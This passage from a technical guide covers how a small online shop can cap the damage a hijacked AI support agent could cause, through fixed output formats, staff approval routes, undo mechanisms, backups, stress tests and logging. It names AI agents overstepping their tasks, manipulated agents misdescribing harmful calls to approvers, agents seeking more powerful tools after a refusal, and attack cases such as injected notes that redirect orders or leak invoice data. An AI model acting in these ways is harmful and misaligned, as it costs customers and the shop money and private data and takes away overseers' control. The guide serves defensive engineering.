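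1. The customer logs in, and the model reads the ticket and a menu with four items: order status, refund, change of address and pass to staff.
2. The model returns one menu item, an order number and, if needed, a new address. The format leaves no room for other text.
3. The program checks that the order belongs to the customer, takes the price from the order record and applies the caps and budgets.
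4. The program carries out the action and doesn't return the result to the model that read the ticket.
5. The program fills in a standard reply, or a second model writes one from the action and its result, without seeing the ticket.

The false warehouse notice can still lead the model to choose a change of address, but only for one order belonging to whoever sent the ticket. An injection in a seller's note does nothing because neither model reads the note. The shop also has to keep other seller text, including product names, out of the second model's input. A standard reply avoids that risk, although a customer could still see a misleading product name in it.

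The fixed format in step 2 matters because a model's summary of a ticket can repeat an injection from the ticket. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this problem in a medical chatbot that summarizes a patient's symptoms before deleting the original message. Their strictest version of the chatbot replaces the free-text summary with fixed fields.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A customer who wants a refund for one mug and a new address for another needs two tickets or help from staff, unless a programmer extends the format. If a customer mentions that the broken mug was a wedding present, the reply can't mention it. The shop could let the model choose from a few standard openings, including an apology for a damaged gift, without passing any of the customer's words to the second model.

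The manager's analysis agent needs a different design because the manager is trusted but the data isn't. Code-then-execute suits it well. If the first query returns nothing, the manager can rephrase the question, which a customer waiting for a refund shouldn't have to do.

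## Approving exceptions and undoing damage

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle with a faulty switch, and the example shop finds it in 3,000 orders. Staff want to mark all of them as recalled, which also stops unshipped kettles from going out. With a cap of five orders per call, this would take 600 calls. Raising the cap for the afternoon would be quicker, but the higher cap would also apply to every ticket that arrived during that time, including an attacker's. Large legitimate jobs need a separate route that doesn't change the everyday cap.

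### A recall of 3,000 orders

The bulk route could work like this (all details invented):

1. An employee requests the job on a staff page. The support agent has no tool for starting one, so a ticket can't start one either.
2. The program finds the matching orders without changing them. It saves the list of order numbers and the current status of each.
3. It shows a preview to a named approver, who must be a different person from the requester.
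4. If the approver agrees, the program creates a one-time allowance. It covers only that list and that change, and it expires after 30 minutes.
5. The program makes the change and keeps the old values. If an order's status has changed since the preview, the program skips that order and reports it to staff.
6. The allowance is now used up. The cap of five applied to the support agent throughout.

The approver has to approve a fixed list of orders rather than a filter, because more orders could match the filter by the time the change runs. Requiring two approvers means one stolen login isn't enough to approve a change, and personal accounts let the shop find out later who approved what.

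The bulk route also needs its own limit, perhaps 5,000 orders per job, because approvers make mistakes. Refunds should be a separate job because they would total $90,000 at $30 a kettle, and a refund is harder to reverse than a change to an order's status.

### What the approver should see

Nobody can read 3,000 orders carefully, so the preview has to summarize them. The approver's screen might look like this (all data invented):

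```
Job:          Recall 17
Instruction:  "Recall every K-200 kettle sold since March"
Change:       set order status to "recalled"
Orders:       3,000 (2,600 delivered, 400 in the warehouse)
Order value:  $90,000
Check first:  12 orders that also contain other items
Emails:       3,000, held for one hour
Undo:         exact for the status; none for emails once sent
Requester:    M. Okafor, operations
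```

The approver should be able to open any order on the list, starting with the 12 unusual ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The line about undoing follows that suggestion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

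*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

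Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
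| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen described the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the steps behind it. For example, the description could be that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organizing them is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

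The facts on the approval screen should come from the enforcement point, because a manipulated agent can describe a harmful call as a harmless one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98 percent of harmful requests when a gateway wrote the description from the actual call, compared with 30 percent when the agent wrote it. The study didn't test people, who may respond differently, but they also can't spot an extra recipient if the screen leaves it out.

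### Where the 93 percent figure comes from

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. The figure comes from a single sentence in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post by John Hughes. The post presents it as a sign of approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve, and introduces a mode in which a model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's riskier actions.

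The 93 percent approval rate doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. The post gives no breakdown by risk or over time, and most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful (figures invented). A careful user could approve 93 percent by refusing all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones that weren't needed, while a careless user could reach the same rate by refusing 70 harmless requests and approving all 10 harmful ones.

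To measure fatigue, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and how people's decisions change over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to providing this. It gives a higher approval figure, 97 percent, and reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

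That decline is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or about 40 percent. The rates are far apart, but people in both experiments approved many harmful or excessive actions.

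### Fewer and larger requests

If the recall were subject to the ordinary cap and each call needed approval, someone would have to answer 600 prompts. That would take five and a half hours at 33 seconds each, the median time for the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The approver would probably stop reading long before the end, or turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had allowed actions to run without asking.

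Some evidence suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety, such as disliking the approach, but they must have read the plans to do so.

A harmful item can also go unnoticed in a batch of thousands of harmless ones. The shop should put only one type of change in each batch and have the program check every order against the recall rule. The approver can then focus on whether the rule is right and review the exceptions.

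The shop can also reduce the number of approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. Progent needs approval only for policy updates that add permissions, which were 6 percent of its updates on AgentDojo.

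A model could review some of the remaining requests. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the check missed 17 percent, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and changing 3,000 customers' orders is such a change.

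### Which actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. Others are exactly reversible, such as creating a file that the agent can later delete. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make up for them, usually at a cost, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. Irreversible actions include a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

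For the invented shop, the classes might look like this:

| Action | Class | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change the address on an order still in the warehouse | Exactly reversible | Restore the old address |
| Send a parcel to the wrong address | Compensable | Send a replacement |
| Email a customer the wrong delivery date | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Refund $500 to an attacker who then withdraws it | Irreversible | Absorb the loss |
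| Email a customer's home address to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the customer |

A tool can belong to more than one class. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, which works for a wrong date but not for a leaked address. If a tool can perform both compensable and irreversible actions, the shop should treat it as irreversible unless the program can tell them apart.

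The class can also change over time. Once a parcel leaves the warehouse, restoring the old address in the database no longer helps. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't reduce these losses, since planning can't unsend an email. Developers can reduce them by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. The Irreversibility Budget assigns a value to whatever loss remains.

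### Soft deletion and delayed execution

With soft deletion, the program marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data for a set time. This doesn't help when someone overwrites a record, so the shop also needs a history of old values that the agent's role can't change. If the recall turns out to be a mistake, the program can reverse it with one statement (all data invented):

```sql
UPDATE orders AS o SET status = h.old_status
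  FROM order_history AS h
  WHERE h.order_id = o.id AND h.job = 'recall-17'
    AND o.status = h.new_status;
UPDATE 2991
```

The last condition leaves out nine orders that staff have changed since the recall. Automatically restoring the orders' old status would have overwritten those changes.

With delayed execution, the shop holds the 3,000 recall emails for an hour, during which any staff member can cancel them. This is the only kind of undo that works for email. It also suits refunds, although customers will dislike waiting longer for their money.

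Railway responded to the PocketOS incident by adding a delay of this sort. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deleting a volume through the company's programming interface would now take 48 hours to become permanent. Deletions made through the dashboard already had this delay. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the recovery window covered only dashboard deletions. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

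The window doesn't cover every way of destroying data. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing a volume on 7 May and was told that deleting a volume starts the 48 hours but wiping it doesn't. An agent that can do both can therefore avoid the delay by wiping. The shop's agent also shouldn't have any tool that empties the trash early or edits the history table.

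### Backups and point-in-time recovery

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* compares three kinds:

| Kind of backup | How far back it goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the volume | 6 days to 3 months, depending on the schedule | Wiping the volume deletes its snapshots |
| Point-in-time recovery | About 4 weeks | Lost if someone deletes the project or volume |
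| Separate export, stored elsewhere | As long as the owner keeps it | Misses changes since the last export |

Point-in-time recovery combines a full copy of the database with a log of every later change. To restore the database as it was at 1:59 a.m., the software loads the latest full copy from before then and replays the log up to that minute. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* explains that the restored database appears beside the live one, which keeps running.

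Suppose an attacker starts redirecting the shop's orders at 2 a.m. and has redirected 600 by the time staff notice at 9 a.m. Staff can restore a separate copy of the database to 1:59 a.m. and use it to correct only those 600 orders. Restoring the live database to that time would erase every genuine order and address change made since.

The feature has to be on before anything goes wrong, because the log can't cover the period before it was turned on. On Railway, a restored database holds a credential that can both read and write to the archive, so an agent that found it could damage the backups. The credential therefore belongs in the inventory.

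Railway's guide also recommends that the owner practice by restoring an export into a scratch database, comparing the number of rows with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the export was. If the restore takes six hours and the only surviving export is a day old, the shop should expect to be offline for six hours and lose a day of orders.

### Atomix and Cordon

A database transaction can undo several changes together, but an agent's task may also involve bookings, payments and emails in unconnected systems. Two research systems from 2026, Atomix and Cordon, extend the idea of a transaction to such tasks.

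Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If every step succeeds, Atomix releases the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, possibly for a fee, and discards the email.

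In a test on simulated retail support tasks, each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a deliberate fault. With Atomix, the agent finished 57 percent of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most other methods. Replaying the task from a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53 percent. But in a separate test with 500 emails that should not have gone out, checkpoint replay sent 200, while Atomix sent none and still delivered all 500 valid emails.

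These results depend on someone labeling each action correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether a task should be done, so if a manipulated agent completes every step without an error, Atomix releases its emails unless the developer has added a content check.

Cordon makes such a check central. As Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe it, the system works in three stages:

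1. The agent changes a shadow copy of its files, and its messages go into an outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message came from.
2. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together.
3. If they pass, Cordon makes the changes real and sends the messages. If not, it discards the shadow copy and the outbox. An approval covers one action, one destination and one period of time, much like the allowance for the recall.

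In one test case, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it had permission to use. A check on the location would have allowed this. Cordon counted the files the command had deleted in the shadow copy and discarded the deletions because the count was above its limit. That limit is an action cap, which Cordon applies after measuring a command's effect but before the effect reaches the real files.

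Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 test workflows. Methods based on existing defenses stopped it in 14 and detected it only afterwards in another five. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would stop other attacks. Undoing the changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 rollback trials. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. When Cordon asked for approval and always received it, the average time for the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

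The invented shop could hold each ticket's calls in an outbox until the ticket ends. If an attacker got the agent to redirect an order and then refund it, a check at the end of the ticket would find both calls and could stop them before the money or the goods left. But neither Atomix nor Cordon can control a tool that bypasses it or take back an email it has already sent.

### Leaks and late discoveries

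Zhai and colleagues classify a database query as an action that needs no undoing, because it leaves the database unchanged. But a query can still expose private data. If the support agent looks up a customer's address and includes it in a reply to an attacker, restoring a backup won't make the address private again. Unlike a leaked password, which the shop can replace, a home address is hard to change. Good backups may therefore justify a somewhat higher cap on changes to the database, but they never justify a higher cap on lookups.

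The shop has to notice a harmful change while it can still be undone. Suppose an attacker redirects an order at 2 a.m., the parcel leaves at 8 a.m., and the customer complains 10 days later (figures invented). The shop could have fully undone the change only in the six hours before the parcel left. It could allow more time by holding recently redirected parcels for a day, and it could email the customer at the old contact address, since the customer is most likely to spot a false change.

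Backups expire too. Railway keeps its point-in-time archive for MySQL databases for only seven days, so it would not help a shop that learned of the damage on the tenth day. A volume deletion can be cancelled only within 48 hours. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link to cancel it. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads that email over the weekend, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening.

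## Testing whether the limits hold

A budget with a bug looks the same as a working one until someone tries to exceed it. Before the invented shop lets its support agent answer real tickets, it should try to break the agent's limits on a test copy. It should also test whether honest customers still get help, because an agent that refused every request would pass the first test.

### Replacing the model with a script

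The first test can use a short script instead of a language model. The blast radius is calculated as if an attacker controlled every call, so the script can make the calls directly, using the agent's own login and tools. A model would test the limits less thoroughly, because some injections fail against it and it may never make the largest call.

1. Staff copy the database, fill it with made-up customers and connect the refund tool to a payment service's test mode. The copy has no connection to the live systems.
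2. Before running anything, they calculate the most damage the limits should allow.
3. The script makes the largest call each tool permits, at 10 calls a minute for eight hours. It never requests the same record twice.
4. Staff count the records the script received, the rows that changed and the money that went out. They don't rely on the enforcement point's log, because a bug that leaves a refund out of the budget may leave it out of the log too.
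5. They compare these counts with the calculated bound.

Suppose a lookup returns at most five records and draws on a bucket that holds 100 records and refills at 50 an hour. A refund is capped at $50 and draws on a bucket that holds $800 and refills at $50 an hour. In eight hours, the script should get at most C + rT, which is 100 + 50 × 8 = 500 records and $800 + $50 × 8 = $1,200 in refunds (all figures invented).

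If the script retrieves 520 records, the limit isn't being fully enforced. If it retrieves only 40, its login may have expired before it reached the limit. A valid run ends close to the limit, with refusals that give the limit as the reason.

One protection can also hide a fault in another. While the row policy works, the script can read only one customer's data and may never reach the five-record cap. The shop should therefore run the script once with everything on and again with the row policy turned off in the copy. The second run shows what the caps would still protect if the agent ever connected through the wrong database account.

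### Trying to break the totals

A script that makes one call at a time will miss most faults in a budget. The next runs put the count under stress (all figures invented):

| Test | What the script does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous calls | Sends 50 refunds of $50 at once when $100 is left | Two refunds go out |
| Retries | Blocks the payment service's reply, then repeats the request | One refund goes out, and the budget pays for it once |
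| Restart | Stops the program between reserving money and paying it | The budget is no fuller after the restart |
| Parallel sessions | Opens 100 sessions from 20 customer accounts | 500 records in eight hours, as with one session |
| Sub-agents | Splits the work among 10 sub-agents, which delegate it again | The same totals as for one agent |

The test of simultaneous calls needs hundreds of repetitions, because the error appears only when two calls arrive at almost the same moment.

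Routes around the enforcement point are harder to test because a script tries only the routes its author thought of. It can try to connect to the database directly, use every credential in the inventory and call removed tools by name, but someone then has to look for other routes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. (US federal agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.) The document recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

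The same document recommends drills, which would let the shop measure T, the time until someone stops the agent. A manager could start the script one night without warning the staff on duty and time how long they take to shut it down. If the shop assumed half an hour and the staff take four hours, every limit based on that assumption is too loose.

### Replaying ordinary work

A false refusal is a legitimate call that the limits block. To count false refusals, the shop can replay 1,000 past tickets that it didn't use to choose the caps, since the caps already fit the tickets it did use.

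The test should first send the recorded tool calls through the enforcement point at their original intervals. Replaying a week's calls in ten minutes would empty the rate-limit buckets and cause refusals that no customer would have seen. Spacing the calls evenly would hide the Monday morning rush.

Then the real agent should work through the same tickets, because recorded calls don't show what a model does after a call is refused. It might pass the ticket to staff, as the shop wants. It might also retry until the customer gives up, or look for a more powerful tool, as models often did in ToolPrivBench.

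Suppose the limits block legitimate calls in 20 of the 1,000 tickets. In two tickets, the blocked call is a lookup of more than five records. In the other 18, it is a refund above $50, and 12 of those refunds are for $100 or less. Raising the refund cap to $100 would mean staff no longer have to handle those 12 tickets. It would also double what an attacker can take in one call, but the overnight maximum would still be $1,200, because the bucket sets that total. If a second replay shows that the larger refunds don't empty the bucket, the higher cap is probably worth it.

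A small replay can miss rare problems. If a replay of n independent tickets produces no false refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 tickets, that upper limit is 0.3 percent, or about one false refusal a day in a shop that gets 300 tickets a day.

### A pass-or-fail table

The shop should write down the passing values before the tests, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Here each damage figure is the worst from any run, and the last two rows come from replaying the 1,000 tickets with the real agent and the original $50 cap (all figures invented):

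| Measure | To pass | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers' records exposed in eight hours, row policy on | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Records exposed in eight hours, row policy off | At most 500 | 500 | Pass |
| Refunds paid in eight hours | At most $1,200 | $1,350 | **Fail** |
| Tickets completed correctly | At least 920 | 931 | Pass |
| Tickets passed to staff | At most 70 | 62 | Pass |

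The extra $150 came from three refunds issued during the test of simultaneous calls. The likely cause is a gap between checking the budget and reducing it. Once a programmer has closed the gap, the shop should repeat every test, since the fix could break something else.

Seven tickets are in neither of the last two rows. The agent closed them with a wrong answer or no answer, so staff should read all seven even though the agent passed the test.

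If the shop switches to a new model, it needs to repeat the replay but not the script's runs, because the script doesn't use a model. It needs to repeat both if it adds a tool or changes the database.

### Why the attack success rate is not enough

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. A $5 refund and the theft of the whole customer table each count as one success.

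To include the size of the damage, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the average loss when it does. Then:

expected loss per attempt = p × d

The worst-case loss is the largest loss that any series of calls could cause in a given period, however unlikely that series is. For a token bucket with capacity C and refill rate r, the worst-case loss over a period of length T is C + rT.

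Compare two shops. Shop A uses a model that is easy to hijack, but it allows one refund of up to $50 per ticket and has the refund bucket from the test. Shop B uses a much more resistant model and no caps, so one hijack can run all night and cost the $3 million calculated for the uncapped support agent (all figures invented):

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 0.1% |
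| Loss from one hijack | $50 | $3 million |
| Expected loss per attempt | $10 | $3,000 |
| Worst-case loss in a 10-hour night | $1,300 | $3 million |

Judged by attack success rate, Shop B is 200 times safer. Its expected loss is 300 times higher.

Expected loss can mislead too. If Shop B improved its model until only one attack in 300,000 worked, its expected loss would also be $10 per attempt, but a single hijack could still bankrupt it. To show that its model was that good, Shop B would need about 900,000 attacks in a row without a success, by the 3/n rule, and that would cover only the kinds of attack it tried. Shop A can check its worst case with a script in one night.

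The success rate still matters to Shop A. If 20 percent of attacks work, 100 malicious tickets would lead to about 20 hijacks and $1,000 in refund requests, enough to empty an $800 bucket. Honest customers would then have to wait for their refunds.

### What to log

Staff need to be able to work out afterwards what the agent did and which limit stopped it. OWASP's *Input threats*, from an open community of security experts, recommends recording the date, time, user, inputs, outputs and system behavior. For action caps, the log also needs the effect of each call and the state of the budget. One entry might look like this (all data invented):

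```
Time:       02:14:07
Session:    88213, customer 1003
Versions:   agent 4, limits 12
Call:       change_address, order 70940, "9 Dock Road"
Effect:     0 orders changed
Decision:   refused, address budget
Budget:     0 of 10 orders left
```

The shop should log allowed calls as well as refused ones, since a thief who works slowly may never trigger a refusal. For lookups, it should record customer numbers instead of names and addresses, so that a thief can't get those details from the log. The agent must also be unable to change the log. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes keeping a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter.

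### Reading refusals as warnings

A refusal means that a limit worked, but also that something tried to exceed it. The pattern usually suggests the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers' tickets lead to the same new address | An injection in text that many sessions read | Pause address changes and find the text |
| One account requests $500, then $100, then $50 | Someone is looking for the cap | Have staff review the account |
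| One kind of honest request keeps failing | The cap is too low, or a tool is missing | Replay those tickets with a different limit |
| Refusals stop completely | Calls may be bypassing the enforcement point | Run the script again |

The replay also provides a baseline for an alert. If two in every 1,000 ordinary tickets lead to a refused lookup, a shop with 300 tickets a day should average 0.6 refusals a day. If these refusals are independent, five or more in one day would happen by chance about once in seven years, so five is a sensible threshold for the alert.

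NIST, NSA and CISA call an event a "near-miss" if it presented a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one, and they note that near-misses can reveal weak controls. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker instructed through prompt injection. The shop shouldn't copy that exclusion into its alerts, because staff often can't tell at first whether an attacker or the model's own mistake caused a refused call.

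### Reviewing permissions and caps

AWS recommends checking every quarter for permissions that agents no longer use and removing them. The shop can review its caps at the same time. If no legitimate ticket has needed more than two records since the last review, a cap of five is probably too high. A tool unused for a quarter may still be necessary for a yearly job, but the shop can move that job to the bulk route that staff approve.

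Some changes need checking before the review. A faster agent, a price rise or a second agent with its own budget can each raise the possible loss even if the existing caps don't change.

### What OWASP, AWS and NIST ask for

Published guidance consistently recommends least privilege but rarely mentions numerical limits. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes harmful actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its remedies include removing unneeded tools, using narrow ones, running the agent under the user's identity and having a person approve high-impact actions. It lists rate limiting separately, as a measure that can limit the damage but won't prevent the problem. It gives no figures and doesn't mention a cap on records per call.

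OWASP's 2026 list puts more weight on containing damage. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, an article from the security firm Mend, reports that the list opens with advice to build systems in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. The security firm Invicti notes that the entry on unbounded consumption now calls for spending caps and circuit breakers for agents, because limits on the number of requests are no longer enough. That entry is about attackers running up computing costs, so applying it to refund caps would be an extension.

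In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list of risks for agents, which includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Fidelis Security illustrates this risk with a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its token allows more than the task needs. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, since an agent with the right permissions may still have too much freedom to use them unsupervised. The principle leaves developers to decide how tight the bounds should be.

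AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* gives the most specific advice on quantities. It recommends budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, with a cap on tool calls per session. Software outside the agent should check these limits before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. The budgets are meant to control the cost of running the agent, so they don't count customer records or refunds. AWS also suggests slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget, which makes sense for computing costs. The shop's budgets need a firm stop, because a thief would still get the data if the agent only slowed down.

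NIST's 2026 publications on agents are mostly groundwork. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports what commenters told the agency about agent security and sets no requirements. The most frequent requests in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) include least privilege, a deterministic layer that enforces policy, and monitoring with rollback, but not caps on quantity. According to Biometric Update's summary, NIST's October tenets for agent identity call for minimal, temporary and revocable access.

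| Guidance | Main requirement | Limits on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, excessive agency (2025) | Minimal tools, permissions and autonomy | Rate limiting, with no figures |
| OWASP, unbounded consumption (2026) | Control of computing costs | Spending caps and circuit breakers |
| OWASP, least agency | Minimum autonomy for bounded tasks | The developer sets the bounds |
| AWS, least privilege | Narrow, temporary permissions and quarterly reviews | None |
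| AWS, cost controls | Checks outside the agent before each call | Budgets per cycle, task and day; a cap on calls per session |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, technical controls | Least privilege, network allowlists and testing by attack | None |

NIST also plans to adapt its main catalog of security controls to AI. On the October 2026 page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, the versions for single agents and for groups of agents are only proposed use cases. An auditor who asks how many records the shop's agent can expose in a night therefore won't have a standard figure for comparison, and the shop will have to justify its limit with its own damage estimate and test results.
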